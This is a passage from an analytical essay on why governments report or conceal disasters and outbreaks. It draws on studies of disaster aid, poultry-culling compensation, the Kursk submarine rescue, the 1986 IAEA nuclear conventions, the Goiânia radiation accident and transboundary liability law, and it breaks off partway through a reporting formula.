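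Cohen and Werker (2008) added statistics that they describe as preliminary in *The Political Economy of "Natural" Disasters*. In one comparison, from Werker's slides, landlocked countries had 8.5 disaster deaths per million people and countries with a coast had 19.0. That fits the theory, because relief agencies find landlocked countries harder to reach, but those countries also have no tsunamis and fewer severe storms. They also had more people affected by disasters, which doesn't obviously suggest better prevention.

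In *Aid, catastrophes and the Samaritan's dilemma*, Raschky and Schwindt studied 5,089 major disasters in 81 developing countries between 1979 and 2012. They tested whether past foreign aid was related to the number of disasters and the death toll, and concluded that past aid weakens governments' incentives to protect their people. An earlier working paper, *Aid, natural disasters and the samaritan's dilemma*, also allowed for the opposite effect, since aid can pay for prevention. It found that the harmful effect was the larger of the two for storms, but the results for floods and earthquakes were mixed.

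Raschky and Schwindt use past aid, so they do not mistake the money that follows a disaster for its cause. But they still cannot directly observe how much care a country takes. A high death toll may reflect a powerful storm or bad housing, and donors tend to give more to poor and badly governed countries, which would probably lose more people anyway. Statistical controls can remove only part of this problem. These studies make it plausible that aid reduces prevention, but they do not show how large the effect is or whether it extends to disease surveillance.

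### Politics on both sides

Help is also a weaker inducement if a government cannot be sure of getting it. Werker summarises several studies that found political motives behind disaster relief. Within the United States, Garrett and Sobel (2003) attributed half of the Federal Emergency Management Agency's payments to politics, and Sobel and Leeson (2008) found that presidents declare disasters more often in election years. Need is unlikely to explain the second finding, because the timing of storms does not depend on elections.

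News coverage affects how much foreign aid countries receive after disasters. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) found that the United States gave less relief for disasters abroad when they coincided with big media events such as the Olympics or baseball's World Series. This is stronger causal evidence than most studies of aid provide, because the timing of these events is unrelated to the severity of disasters. Olsen and colleagues (2003) found that media attention, donors' political interests and the presence of relief organisations all affected aid. Cohen and Werker suggest that the United States was reluctant to send food to North Korea mainly because the food might help its government survive.

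If a government thinks it has only an even chance of receiving $100 million in help, the offer is worth $50 million to it. If it would have the same chance of help after outsiders exposed the outbreak, and the probability of exposure, q, is 0.6, reporting gains it only $20 million. Governments on bad terms with the main donors therefore have little to gain from reporting, though their outbreaks may be the hardest for outsiders to detect. When aid depends on news coverage, the incentive to report early is weaker still, because five cases of an unknown illness attract less attention than several hundred deaths.

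Governments that receive aid also make political choices about what to report. In 1972 Burundi's Tutsi-led government responded to a Hutu revolt by killing an estimated quarter of a million people. It then asked for humanitarian aid only in the capital and in areas it had officially declared stricken. Cohen and Werker describe these areas as important Tutsi constituencies. The emergency was real, but the government's request directed donors away from many of the victims.

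### Compensation for culled poultry

Animal health officials have dealt with these problems more practically. When bird flu reaches a farm, they usually kill every bird there and often those on nearby farms. According to FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, compensation is meant to reduce owners' losses and encourage them to report outbreaks. The World Bank's *Enhancing Control of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza in Developing Countries through Compensation* (2006) reviews what countries paid and what happened.

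It recommends paying 75 to 90 percent of what a healthy bird sold for at the farm before the outbreak, and never less than 50 percent or more than 100 percent. Paying the full price makes sense mainly for a country's first outbreak. Actual rates in developing countries ranged from about 15 to 100 percent.

| Place | Compensation for a culled bird |
|---|---|
| Thailand, January–May 2004 | 100 percent of its value |
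| Thailand, July–December 2004 | 75 percent |
| Indonesia, 2004 | About $1 at first for a bird worth $2, and less in some places |
| Vietnam, at first | 5,000 dong ($0.32), which provinces could top up |
| European Union, planned for 2007 | At most 75 percent, or 80 percent in poorer farming areas |

Low compensation rates led farmers to hide sick birds. In a Southeast Asian country that paid 15 percent, farmers handed over young birds and those in poor condition and sold their best birds at market, even though these were diseased. A North African country stopped compensating small farms, and reports from them stopped while the virus continued to spread there.

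High compensation rates caused different problems. Farmers in disease-free areas presented their birds for culling, and others moved birds between zones to collect more than the market price. In Vietnam's An Giang province, officials accused duck farmers of misreporting the number and type of birds they had lost. After foot-and-mouth disease struck Britain in 2001, the assessed value of animals tripled, partly because markets had closed and nobody could check the prices.

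The recommended rates don't fully prevent this abuse, because prices fall during an outbreak. In Cambodia the price of a broiler chicken dropped from $1.04 to $0.39. A farmer who received 75 percent of the earlier price would get $0.78, twice what the bird was then worth, so anyone who could bring healthy chickens into the culling zone would double their money. The World Bank still recommends using the earlier price, since the outbreak price would leave honest farmers with very little, and relies on movement controls to keep outside birds out.

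The World Bank also admits that little evidence shows that higher rates lead to more reporting. Its case against very low rates rests on case studies, in which countries often changed several policies at once. Indonesia reportedly achieved a reasonable level of culling despite low payments, especially where officials enforced restrictions on movement. Prompt payment seemed to matter most. In one Southeast Asian country, farmers handed over significantly more birds when they were paid within 24 hours than when they waited the usual six weeks or longer.

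A chicken is much easier to compensate for than a lost tourist season, because it has a market price, an official can count it, and the state can kill it whether or not the owner agrees. Compensation schemes usually cover only the animals, not losses outside the farm such as lost tourism, which are generally several times larger than all the farmers' losses combined.

### Remedies and their limits

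Independent checks are the most obvious remedy for false figures. In Vietnam's Ha Tay province, officials compared farmers' claims with a census of animals and published the numbers so that neighbours could dispute them. *Root Causes of Poor Immunisation Data Quality and Proven Interventions* reports that Gavi came to require regular surveys and yearly data reviews from countries applying for support. But a vaccination survey usually measures what happened at least a year earlier, and Gavi had originally chosen official figures because it needed timely data. Outbreak funds can use laboratory tests, which are faster. Such tests helped the smallpox campaign reject false claims, but they work only if the government lets outsiders examine samples, and they detect invented cases more easily than hidden ones.

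Partial payment leaves the recipient with a reason to take care. Suppose an outbreak would cost a country $1 billion, and that spending $5 million a year on market inspections would lower the yearly chance of an outbreak by one percentage point. The inspections would then save the country $10 million a year on average. If a fund covers 28 percent of the losses, roughly the share needed in the earlier example, the country still saves $7.2 million, so it has reason to pay for the inspections. If the fund covers 75 percent, the country saves only $2.5 million, less than the inspections cost, and may cancel them. Setting the share is difficult because the lowest one that will persuade a government to report depends on the government's own estimate of q, which it has no reason to reveal.

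Funders could also reward speed instead of severity. The World Bank suggests paying less for sick birds than for healthy ones and less again for dead ones, since a farmer who waits will have more dead birds. It also suggests a publicised bonus for the first case. Nigeria pays for birds that die before officials arrive if the farmer can prove they were alive when he reported them, so he does not lose money if the government responds slowly. An outbreak fund could similarly offer a fixed sum, whatever the number of deaths, and reduce it for each day between the first positive laboratory test and the notification.

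A bonus for prompt reporting would create new incentives to cheat. A government could alter the date of the test, or discourage laboratories from testing until it had decided what to do. It might also report every unexplained fever in case one of them earned the bonus. The fund could limit what it spent on false alarms by confirming cases before paying, but other countries might impose travel bans before the results came back.

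Some remedies for carelessness would make reporting worse. Cohen and Werker propose paying governments more when fewer of their people die in natural disasters, so that they profit from good years instead of bad ones. Applied to outbreaks, this would reward governments for hiding deaths. Cohen and Werker also recommend delivering relief locally, beyond the reach of a corrupt central government. That reduces theft but also removes much of what a government might hope to gain by asking for help.

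A funder can partly escape the Samaritan's dilemma by committing itself to rules in advance. *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma* finds that private rules of this kind can reduce the problem, using the example of an association that governed poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s. For outbreaks, a fund could send doctors and supplies to every affected country and promise a separate cash reward only to governments that reported on time. Refusing a late government the cash would be easier than refusing it doctors, since patients would still get care. Some difficulty would remain, because a poor country in an epidemic would have good uses for the money even if its government had reported late.

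## The Kursk submarine and the refusal of foreign rescue

An offer of help can encourage a government to raise the alarm only if it wants the help. In August 2000 the Russian nuclear submarine *Kursk* sank in the Barents Sea with 118 people aboard. Britain and Norway had divers and equipment that could reach it, but Russia took days to accept their help, and everyone aboard died. The accident was also a possible danger to other countries, because the submarine's two reactors lay on the seabed about 250 kilometres from Norway.

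### From the explosions to the open hatch

The *Kursk* was taking part in the Russian navy's first large exercise in more than a decade. At 11:29 on Saturday 12 August a practice torpedo exploded in its bow, and just over two minutes later several torpedo warheads went off. Seismic stations as far away as Alaska recorded the second explosion. Sailors on the cruiser that was the exercise's target felt their ship shudder and reported it to fleet headquarters, which ignored the report.

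The Northern Fleet took 11 hours to declare an emergency. According to a Norwegian intelligence report quoted in The Intercept's *Sinking of Russian Nuclear Submarine Known to West Much Earlier Than Stated* (2019), three and a half hours passed before the fleet suspected any trouble aboard the Kursk, and another hour and a half before it began calling the submarine. The submarine's radios often failed, so its silence alarmed nobody at first. The main rescue ship, a converted timber carrier, left port only after midnight.

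Norwegian intelligence issued its report that same Saturday, although Norway's military told the press it had only realised on Monday that there had been an accident. Senior American officials also knew on Saturday. The chance of discovery, q in the opening rule, was therefore close to one. But neither government told the public before Russia did, perhaps because that would have revealed how closely they were watching the exercise. Discovery by foreign spies puts less pressure on a government than discovery by a laboratory that publishes its results.

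On Sunday the fleet's commander, Admiral Vyacheslav Popov, told reporters the exercise had been a great success, though he already knew the *Kursk* was missing. Russia made its first public statement on Monday 14 August. Officials said the submarine had developed minor technical trouble on Sunday, that rescuers were pumping air into it and that everyone aboard was alive. In fact it had sunk on Saturday, most of the crew had died within minutes, and the navy had no way of supplying air.

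Several governments offered help, and news reports mentioned offers as early as Monday. Defence Minister Igor Sergeyev told the American embassy that the rescue was well under way. In bad weather and strong currents, Russian rescue craft repeatedly failed to attach to the submarine's rear escape hatch. *The Kursk Accident* (Chuen, Moltz and Sokov, 2000) records the official claims day by day. On 16 August, for example, the authorities said without explanation that the crew had enough oxygen to last until 25 August.

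Russia formally asked Britain for help that day and Norway the next. US President Bill Clinton also telephoned President Vladimir Putin on 16 August to renew an American offer, according to Gollust (2000) in *Clinton-Putin*, but Russia had still not accepted it by 18 August. The British mini-submarine LR5 reached Norway by air on the day of the request, then travelled some 900 nautical miles by ship, arriving on the evening of 19 August. The Norwegian divers arrived early the next morning. They opened the outer hatch at 07:45 on 21 August and the inner one later that day, and found no survivors.

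The Norwegian divers took about a day to open the hatch, which the Russian navy had failed to do in a week. Cockburn (2000), in *After 8 days, divers start to solve the riddle of the sunken 'Kursk'*, reported that they spent hours tapping along the hull, failed to free the hatch with hammers and sent for heavier tools. Bellona (2010), an environmental group, later wrote that they opened it in 50 minutes, which exaggerates the contrast with the navy. The divers might have been faster with better cooperation. Russian specialists warned them to turn a valve anticlockwise or it would break, but it finally opened when they turned it clockwise.

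### Why Russia refused

The Russian government never gave a consistent explanation. Sergeyev denied refusing any help. Putin told the crew's relatives that the navy had accepted help as soon as it was offered, on Wednesday 16 August. They shouted him down because they had heard on the news that help had been offered on Monday.

The most direct testimony comes from Vice-Admiral Nikolai Konorev, who told reporters that the navy had "deep confidence" in its own rescue capsules. He had a motive to say this, because overconfidence is less shameful than leaving men to die to protect a secret. But the navy kept sending its capsules down, which fits his account. The confidence was badly misplaced. Igor Kurdin, who chaired a club of submarine officers, told Euronews (2015) that "there was nothing to rescue [the crew] with". Former officers told Cockburn that the capsules had never docked with anything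 underwater. The navy had also dismissed its deep-sea divers to save money, and turned them away when they volunteered.

Secrecy clearly affected how the navy treated the submarine. In 1999 officers had disabled its emergency buoy so that an accidental release would not reveal its position to the American fleet. During the rescue the navy confined the Norwegian divers to the stern, and when salvage teams returned in the autumn it let only Russian divers inside, where they removed secret documents. Secrecy may also have caused the refusal, but this is an inference. Sean Guillory, a historian of Russia quoted by The Intercept, argues that any Americans who came to help would have been "taking notes". Still, the *Kursk* was as secret on Wednesday, when Russia let in two members of NATO, as it had been on Monday. Restricting where the divers worked seems to have been enough to protect its secrets.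 Governments can also agree on terms for foreign helpers beforehand, as a 1986 convention does for nuclear accidents.

Suspicion of NATO probably also contributed to the refusal. Officers told Putin that a foreign vessel might have caused the sinking and advised against accepting foreign help. Senior naval commanders blamed a NATO submarine for more than two years, although seismic records indicated explosions aboard the *Kursk*. Accepting help would have meant inviting the culprit to the scene if the commanders believed this explanation, and foreign divers might disprove it if they did not.

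The evidence for wounded pride as a motive is weaker. Bellona's article blames "extremely arrogant Russian admirals", and Guillory suggests that Russia wanted to reassert itself as a leading power. Both explanations are plausible, since the exercise was meant to show that the fleet had recovered from its decline in the 1990s, but they are outsiders' judgements.

The Kremlin was also slow to learn of the sinking. Popov reported it about 12 hours later. Sergeyev told Putin at seven on Sunday morning and advised him not to travel to the fleet's base, and the military assured him that it had the situation under control. EBSCO, a reference publisher, speculates that Popov held back "perhaps out of fear of delivering bad news to his superiors". The former Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev thought Putin "was either misled or simply miscalculated", according to RFE/RL's *Divers Discover 'Kursk' Submarine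 Flooded*. Being misled can excuse Putin for the first day or two, but by Monday he could have learned about the foreign offers from the news.

Putin gave Clinton his own account three weeks later. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (2000) records him saying that he was "caught between bad options and worse options". He said some people had told him that sending in a small submarine immediately would have raised his ratings, but he thought public relations should not drive such a decision. He did not say whether he meant a foreign submarine. He also told Clinton that the whole crew seemed to have died within 60 or 90 seconds. If he believed that in August, it would help explain the lack of urgency, but his officials were telling the public at the time that the men were alive.

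### Whether earlier help could have saved the survivors

Putin was wrong about the 60 or 90 seconds. Twenty-three men in the rear of the submarine survived the explosions and gathered in the ninth compartment, beneath the escape hatch. Captain-Lieutenant Dmitri Kolesnikov listed their names in a note at 13:15 and wrote again at 15:15, in the dark. The last notes that divers recovered were written no later than 6 hours and 17 minutes after the sinking. Investigators concluded that the men then dropped a chemical oxygen cartridge into oily water, starting a fire that killed some of them and used up the others' oxygen.

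Estimates of how long the survivors lived vary. Russia's prosecutor general, Vladimir Ustinov, said that all of them died within eight hours. A Dutch salvage team thought they lived two or three hours, but Kolesnikov's second note contradicts this. Vice-Admiral Vladislav Ilyin of the naval staff thought some might have lived for three days. His estimate would fit early reports of tapping from inside the hull, including a claim by Vice-Admiral Mikhail Motsak that sailors had asked for air on the Monday, but later accounts attribute the noises to other causes. The notes and the traces of fire are better evidence, and they support an estimate closer to Ustinov's, although he was also defending the state's decision to charge nobody.

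If Ustinov was right, the last man died at about 19:30 on Saturday, three hours before the fleet declared an emergency, so even an immediate request for foreign help would have come too late. It would probably have been too late even on Ilyin's estimate. The LR5 reached the wreck more than three days after Russia's request, and the divers had the hatch open about five days after it. If Russia had asked when it declared the emergency, and the response had taken as long, the LR5 would have arrived on 16 August and the divers would have opened the hatch on the 17th. Men who lived for three days would have died on the 15th. Help might have taken even longer to arrive after a request on Saturday, because Britain had evidently prepared the LR5 before Russia asked for it.

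Deputy Prime Minister Ilya Klebanov, who headed the government's inquiry, also doubted that the Norwegians would have changed much by arriving earlier. He was probably right, but this doesn't justify the refusal. In August, nobody in charge knew when the men had died. The government turned away people who might have reached the crew while publicly claiming that more than a hundred sailors were alive and running out of air.

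### The rescue of AS-28

Russia acted differently in early August 2005, when the mini-submarine AS-28 got caught in underwater equipment off the Kamchatka Peninsula. It lay 190 metres down with seven men inside. AS-28 was designed to keep four people alive for 120 hours, so seven had a little under three days. Russian attempts to free it failed, and Russia quickly asked for help. The United States and Britain both sent remotely operated vehicles. The British vehicle, Scorpio, cut AS-28 loose on 7 August, and all seven men survived.

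One possible reason for the change is better planning. In 2003 NATO and a working group of rescue specialists set up the International Submarine Escape and Rescue Liaison Office in response to the *Kursk*. Its experts, based at Northwood in Britain, promote common rescue procedures, advise navies on training and equipment, and help a country in trouble call out foreign rescue systems. In 2000 British rescuers set off without knowing whether the LR5 would fit the *Kursk*'s hatch, the kind of question such an office can settle in advance. But the office cannot make a government ask for help, and it could speed up the response to AS-28 only once Russia had decided to ask.

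A second possibility is that AS-28 had fewer secrets to protect. It was an unarmed rescue craft 13.5 metres long, of the same type that had failed to reach the *Kursk*'s crew, whereas the *Kursk* was 154 metres long and carried cruise missiles. No foreign navy was under suspicion this time. But the equipment that trapped AS-28 belonged to a hydrophone array, a set of underwater microphones of the kind that navies use to listen for submarines. Russia still let a foreign vehicle with cameras work beside it, so the craft's lower sensitivity cannot be the whole explanation.

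Political memory would explain the concession. Putin was still president, and he had told Clinton in 2000 that his "great fear" was that something similar could happen again. He had also said that the polls showed no damage to his standing. Meduza's *'We couldn't tell the relatives'* (2020) interprets the American transcripts as evidence of an obsession with polling. Tony Wood, a writer quoted in The Intercept, thinks the main lesson Putin drew from the *Kursk* was to control television. If that had been his only lesson, he might have hidden the second accident more carefully.

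Two accidents are too few to separate these causes. Memory is the most likely reason that Russia asked for help, while planning probably explains more of how quickly help came. Greater Russian capability was not a cause, because the navy again could not free its own men. The Moscow Times (2010) reported that the navy had modernised its rescue forces by the tenth anniversary of the *Kursk* disaster. That may save lives, but it could also make the navy more willing to refuse foreign help next time.

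### Research on refusing disaster aid

Governments often refuse aid after natural disasters too. *Rejecting the gift horse* (Nelson, 2010) collected cases from 1982 to 2006 in which developing countries refused some or all international aid. Poorer countries refused less often than richer ones, and dictatorships were no more likely to refuse than democracies. States that had recently changed their political system were particularly likely to refuse publicly and insist that they could cope. Russia in 2000, less than nine years after the Soviet collapse, roughly matches that description, although the study does not cover military accidents.

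*The effects of rejecting aid on recipients' reputations* (Carnegie and Dolan, 2020) offers an explanation for why governments refuse disaster aid. In the model, some governments can handle a disaster alone and others cannot, but foreign observers cannot tell which are which. A capable government refuses aid because it gains little from it. An incapable one may refuse to look capable, if it values its status highly and is rich enough for the bluff to be believable. It then goes without the aid, and if observers realize it is bluffing, it loses status too.

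To test whether refusing aid improves a country's reputation, Carnegie and Dolan surveyed about 750 Americans in 2016. All read about a 2005 earthquake in India, but only some learned that India had declined outside help. That group rated India's status about three points higher on a 100-point scale and was more confident that India could cope. The effect was modest, and it disappeared when the researchers used an imaginary country and again when they surveyed Indians. Carnegie and Dolan argue that Indians knew too much about their government to be fooled.

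Carnegie and Dolan also examined 66 natural disasters between 2004 and 2012 that each killed at least 300 people. Governments refused aid in 32 of them, but later accepted it in five of those cases. Refusal was more common where national income was high relative to the number of deaths, and where military spending was high. The first result is hard to interpret, because a rich country with fewer deaths may refuse aid when it needs less help. They use military spending to measure a desire for status, but a government with a large military also has more secrets. They found only a few cases, such as Myanmar after a cyclone in 2008, in which fear of foreign influence seemed to drive the refusal. A sunken warship would be much more likely than a flood to raise that fear.

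These findings change the value of an offer of help as an inducement. Let V be the practical value of the help to the government, and K the harm from the lost prestige and exposed secrets that accepting it would bring. Because the government can decline, A in the rule is V − K, or zero if K exceeds V. Suppose help worth $100 million has a K of $70 million, so that A is $30 million. If donors double the value of the help to $200 million but send so many ships and officers that K rises to $180 million, A falls to $20 million.

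Carnegie and Dolan therefore advise donors to help quietly. That would have been difficult with the *Kursk*. Foreign governments reportedly made some of their offers in private and Russia still held back, and the press would soon have noticed a rescue fleet. Donors can also reduce K by letting the host government take charge, though this may slow the work. The Norwegian commander, Rear Admiral Einar Skorgen, complained that Russian bureaucracy was delaying decisions, but said the delays had to be accepted because Russia was leading the operation (RFE/RL 2000).

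## The 1986 nuclear assistance convention and the Goiânia accident

The *Kursk* rescuers had to sort out who was in charge during the operation, but governments had agreed on this in advance for nuclear accidents. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in April 1986, Swedish instruments picked up the fallout before the Soviet government announced the accident. Five months later, on 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two treaties in Vienna. One obliges states to warn each other, and the other sets the terms on which they can get help.

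### The duty to warn

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and affect safety in another state. The government must then "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that may be affected. It must also promptly give them the information they need to protect themselves, such as the likely cause, the composition of the release and the weather forecast. Unlike the IHR, the treaty sets no deadline in hours.

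If the effects will stay within the country, the government may notify others but does not have to. Neither treaty excludes military sites by name. The notification treaty covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which on a plain reading includes a submarine's. On that reading, Russia would have had to give notice if a leak from the *Kursk*'s two reactors that could affect Norway had become likely. The treaty's list does not include nuclear weapons, so a government can choose whether to report an accident with a warhead.

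A government gets nothing under this treaty for notifying. One minor provision does raise q, the chance of discovery. A country without nuclear activities can ask the IAEA to study how to set up a radiation monitoring system if it borders a state that has a nuclear programme but has not joined the treaty.

### The terms of help

Under the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, a government that needs help can ask another state, the IAEA or another international organisation. The government specifies what it needs or works that out with the helper. A state that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. A country can also ask for help with an accident that happened elsewhere, so a neighbour in the path of the fallout does not depend on the government responsible to request it.

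The requesting state directs the operation on its own territory, while the helpers name someone to supervise their own staff and equipment. Both sides must keep confidential information secret and use it only for the agreed work. The helpers must try to coordinate with the requesting state before telling the public about the assistance. Either side may ask to end the operation at any time. Terms like these would have addressed some of the Russian navy's likely worries about foreign divers.

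A state can provide help for free, and when deciding whether to charge, it must consider the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities. If the help is not free, the requesting state reimburses the costs. The requesting state must also exempt the helpers from tax and give them immunity from arrest and legal proceedings for what they do in the course of their duties. Except in cases of wilful misconduct, it cannot sue the helpers for damage they cause on its territory, must handle other people's claims against them, and must compensate them for staff who are injured or killed and for lost equipment.

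When it joins, a state can opt out of the main immunities and the rules on claims, or refuse to apply the rules on claims in cases of gross negligence. Such a reservation protects the host but may make foreign experts less willing to come. Both treaties also let states opt out of binding dispute settlement. Neither determines who pays for damage the accident itself causes abroad.

The offer has weaknesses as an inducement. In the terms used for the *Kursk*, confidentiality and control over the operation reduce K, the harm from accepting help, but the bill reduces V, the help's practical value. Suppose help is worth $20 million to a government, the helpers charge $8 million and K is $2 million. The offer is then worth $10 million, or $5 million if there is only an even chance that anyone agrees to help. The treaty also lets a government that concealed an accident ask for help once others have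 found out. If it is just as likely to get help then, and q, the chance that others find out, is 0.6, the offer increases the advantage of reporting over concealment by only $2 million.

The two treaties are also legally separate. A government can notify without asking for help, and it can join one treaty without the other. By the end of 2024, 134 parties had joined the notification treaty and 129 the assistance treaty, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025). But in practice, a request for help reveals the accident even when the government had no duty to report it, as happened in the first test of the assistance treaty.

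### The stolen source in Goiânia

The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) reconstructs the accident almost hour by hour, mainly from information that Brazilian experts supplied. Around the end of 1985, a private radiotherapy institute in Goiânia, a city of about a million people in central Brazil, moved to new premises and left behind a treatment machine containing radioactive caesium-137. The institute did not tell the national regulator, although its licence required it to report such changes. The old clinic was partly demolished, and the machine was left unguarded.

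By 13 September 1987 two men had removed the part that held the source, hoping to sell it as scrap. Both were soon vomiting. On 15 September one saw a doctor, who diagnosed an allergic reaction to bad food. The other kept working on the device at home and pierced the capsule with a screwdriver. On 18 September they sold the pieces to a junkyard manager, who noticed that evening that the capsule glowed blue. He thought the powder inside might be valuable, or even supernatural, and invited friends and relatives to see it. Some took home fragments the size of rice grains, and several people rubbed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter. The manager's six-year-old niece handled the powder while eating.

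On 28 September the manager's wife, convinced that the powder was making everyone ill, took the remains of the source in a bag by bus to the city's public health department. She told a doctor there that it was "killing her family". The doctor left the bag on a desk for some time, then moved it to a chair in the courtyard. Hospital doctors had been treating several of the patients for a tropical disease, but one doctor now suspected radiation.

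The next morning a physicist visiting the city borrowed a radiation meter from a uranium prospecting office. It went off the scale while he was still some distance from the health department, so he assumed it was broken and went back for another. He reached the department just in time to stop the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river. State officials did not believe him at first, but by 3 p.m. someone had telephoned the emergency coordinator of Brazil's National Nuclear Energy Commission, who arrived in Goiânia shortly after midnight.

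| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The institute leaves the source behind | About the end of 1985 | |
| Two men finish removing it | 13 September 1987 | About 21 months |
| The source reaches the health department | 28 September | 15 days |
| The physicist confirms radiation there | 29 September, 10:20 | Less than a day or so |
| The national commission learns of it | 29 September, 15:00 | Under five hours |
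| Brazil informs the IAEA | "Soon after its discovery" | No exact date given |

Health workers screened about 112,000 people, many of whom came because they were afraid, and found 249 contaminated, 129 of them internally. Twenty people went to hospital and four died: the manager's wife, his niece and two junkyard workers. Cleanup crews demolished seven houses and removed about 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste.

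### What the foreign help achieved

The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) had been in force only since February 1987 when Brazil asked for help under it. According to the IAEA's *Radiation sources*, the agency arranged for American medical experts, sent some of its own specialists and radiation dosimeters, and obtained monitoring equipment from six countries. Six governments, including those of Argentina and the Soviet Union, also sent experts or equipment directly to Brazil, so the treaty was not the only way to get help.

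Brazil could probably have coped without most of the foreign help. According to the 1988 report, the country's nuclear institutes were capable of doing what was necessary. They had the situation under control by 3 October, four days after the physicist's discovery. Foreign supplies mattered most for specialised treatment. Doctors gave patients Prussian Blue, a drug that helps the body excrete caesium, and asked a German research institute for more because they expected Brazil's stocks to run out.

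Help that Brazil had received before the accident may have been just as useful. One of the first doctors to treat the patients had finished a three-month IAEA fellowship on radiation accidents only a few months earlier. Brazil's nuclear commission later concluded that the receiving country's infrastructure limits how well foreign assistance works. The commission also wanted customs rules that would let emergency equipment in and out more easily.

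### Whether the offer of help brought the warning sooner

The offer of help could have affected only the last step in the table. For 15 days after the theft, no official knew that the source was missing, and the people handling it did not know what it was. The smallpox campaigns could pay villagers for reports because health workers had shown them a picture of the disease. A reward for finding caesium would have done little in Goiânia unless people could recognise it, which is why the IAEA recommended warning marks that the public would understand. The most useful report would have come from the institute itself in 1985, and that depended on Brazil enforcing the institute's licence.

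Once officials knew about the accident, they could hardly have kept it secret. Journalists were interested by the evening of 29 September, and hundreds of people soon gathered at the city's Olympic stadium for screening. Sales of the state's main products, including cattle, cereals and cotton goods, fell by a quarter in the period after the accident. Public fear in Brazil seems to have caused the drop, so telling the IAEA probably added little to the loss. In the rule's terms, q was close to one and Brazil had little left to lose by notifying.

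The treaty's offer of assistance may still have led Brazil to report the accident. Goiânia lies deep inside Brazil, and the contamination posed no obvious threat to another country, so the notification treaty probably would not have required a report. Brazil reported anyway, to ask for help. But the IAEA also praised Brazil's nuclear commission for being helpful from the outset, so the commission might have shared the news even if it had needed no equipment.

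Other countries could learn from the accident, even though they did not need the warning to protect themselves from fallout. Brazil had itself benefited from the lessons of a very similar accident in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, in 1983. One of the Brazilian team's leaders had read a report on it, so the team mapped the contamination thoroughly before starting to clean up. *Goiania's Legacy*, from the International Radiation Protection Association, says that Brazil's request for a review of the lessons led to more open reporting of radiological accidents elsewhere.

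### Who asks for help

The IAEA's emergency centre responds to about 40 events a year, according to the agency's *Prepared to Respond*. Requests for assistance are presumably fewer, since a state may report an event without wanting help. The agency's public list, *Events*, includes a theft of medical isotopes in Mexico on 7 November 2026, which the Mexican regulator posted three days later, and a trainee radiographer in the United States who received too high a dose in July. Neither country had much to lose by reporting, and both have their own specialists.

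The help available is well suited to accidents like Goiânia. The IAEA's *Assistance Regardless of Distance* describes its Response and Assistance Network, through which states register the experts and equipment they could send abroad. The network can search for lost or stolen radioactive sources, estimate radiation doses, provide medical treatment and assess the consequences of an accident. By the end of 2024, 43 states had registered, up from 35 in early 2020.

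Most serious radiation accidents happen outside the nuclear industry. Of the 80 the IAEA counted from 1945 to 1987, 53 were in ordinary industry, research or medicine. Lost or stolen radioactive sources caused 17 of the 19 deaths it recorded among the public, excluding people exposed beyond the Chernobyl site. Nearly every country uses such sources, while far fewer have reactors. Hospitals and small firms can lose track of old equipment, leaving sources that nobody controls, which specialists call orphaned sources. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA coordinates South American project to remove radioactive sources* reports that some sources in the region had been in hospitals for more than 40 years before the IAEA helped remove them.

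A country with an orphaned source also has good reason to accept foreign help. It may have no hospital that can treat radiation injuries, so V is high, and an abandoned clinic contains no state secrets, so K is low. A country with a large nuclear industry has its own experts and equipment, so V is usually lower. K is higher, because foreign teams might see sensitive technology or draw attention to failures in an industry the government wants to protect. An offer of help is therefore likely to appeal least to the states whose accidents could do the most harm across borders.

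Ukraine is an exception because it has several nuclear power plants and has accepted a great deal of help since Russia's full-scale invasion. The IAEA has kept staff at all five of Ukraine's nuclear sites and had made 150 deliveries of equipment by July 2025, according to the agency's news feed on OpenEI's page *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*. The war had increased Ukraine's needs, and the country probably also welcomed foreign observers at its plants for political reasons.

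In Iran's case, by contrast, the IAEA told its governing board in March 2026 that its emergency centre had tried to contact the country's nuclear regulator during the war and had received no response (IAEA, 2026). The silence may have been deliberate, or the war may have disrupted communications. The agency had to rely partly on radiation readings from neighbouring countries to judge whether anything had leaked. In June it had experts on standby to go to the region (IAEA, 2026), but they could not help inside Iran unless its government let them in.

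## Liability for cross-border damage as a reason to stay silent

The two 1986 nuclear treaties leave open who pays when an accident causes damage abroad. A government that warns its neighbours about an accident also tells them whom to hold responsible, and they may later use its message as evidence in a claim.

### The law of transboundary harm

Transboundary harm is damage that activities in one state's territory, or under its control, cause in another. The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that develops international law, set out the main general rules in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). Under these articles, a state must take appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm or at least minimise the risk. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state that properly regulated a dangerous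 plant hasn't broken it merely because the plant exploded. In an emergency, Article 17 requires the state where it occurs to notify states likely to be harmed "without delay and by the most expeditious means" and give them all the relevant information it has.

The articles on preventing transboundary harm aren't a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). But the duty to prevent environmental harm abroad still binds states, because the International Court of Justice has confirmed that it is part of general international law.

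The International Law Commission's non-binding *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) cover accidents that happen even though the state took care. Under them, victims should receive prompt and adequate compensation, normally from the operator and without having to prove fault. The law may cap the operator's liability, and industry or state funds can then cover some of the remaining losses. The Commission observes that states have accepted liability themselves essentially only for activities in outer space. In most accidents, then, a government's warning exposes a company to claims more than it exposes the treasury, unless the state owns the company or failed in its own duty of prevention.

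Whether these rules cover an outbreak probably depends on its cause. A laboratory leak would count as harm from a hazardous activity, but a virus that jumped from a wild animal to a hunter probably would not. A government may therefore have more reason to hide the cause of an outbreak than to hide the outbreak itself.

### How a claim changes the decision to report

The rule given at the start can include liability. Let L be what a state expects to pay in claims if it reports promptly, and M what it expects to pay if it conceals the accident and others find out. Reporting is the better choice when:

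R + A > (1 − q)C − qP + L − qM

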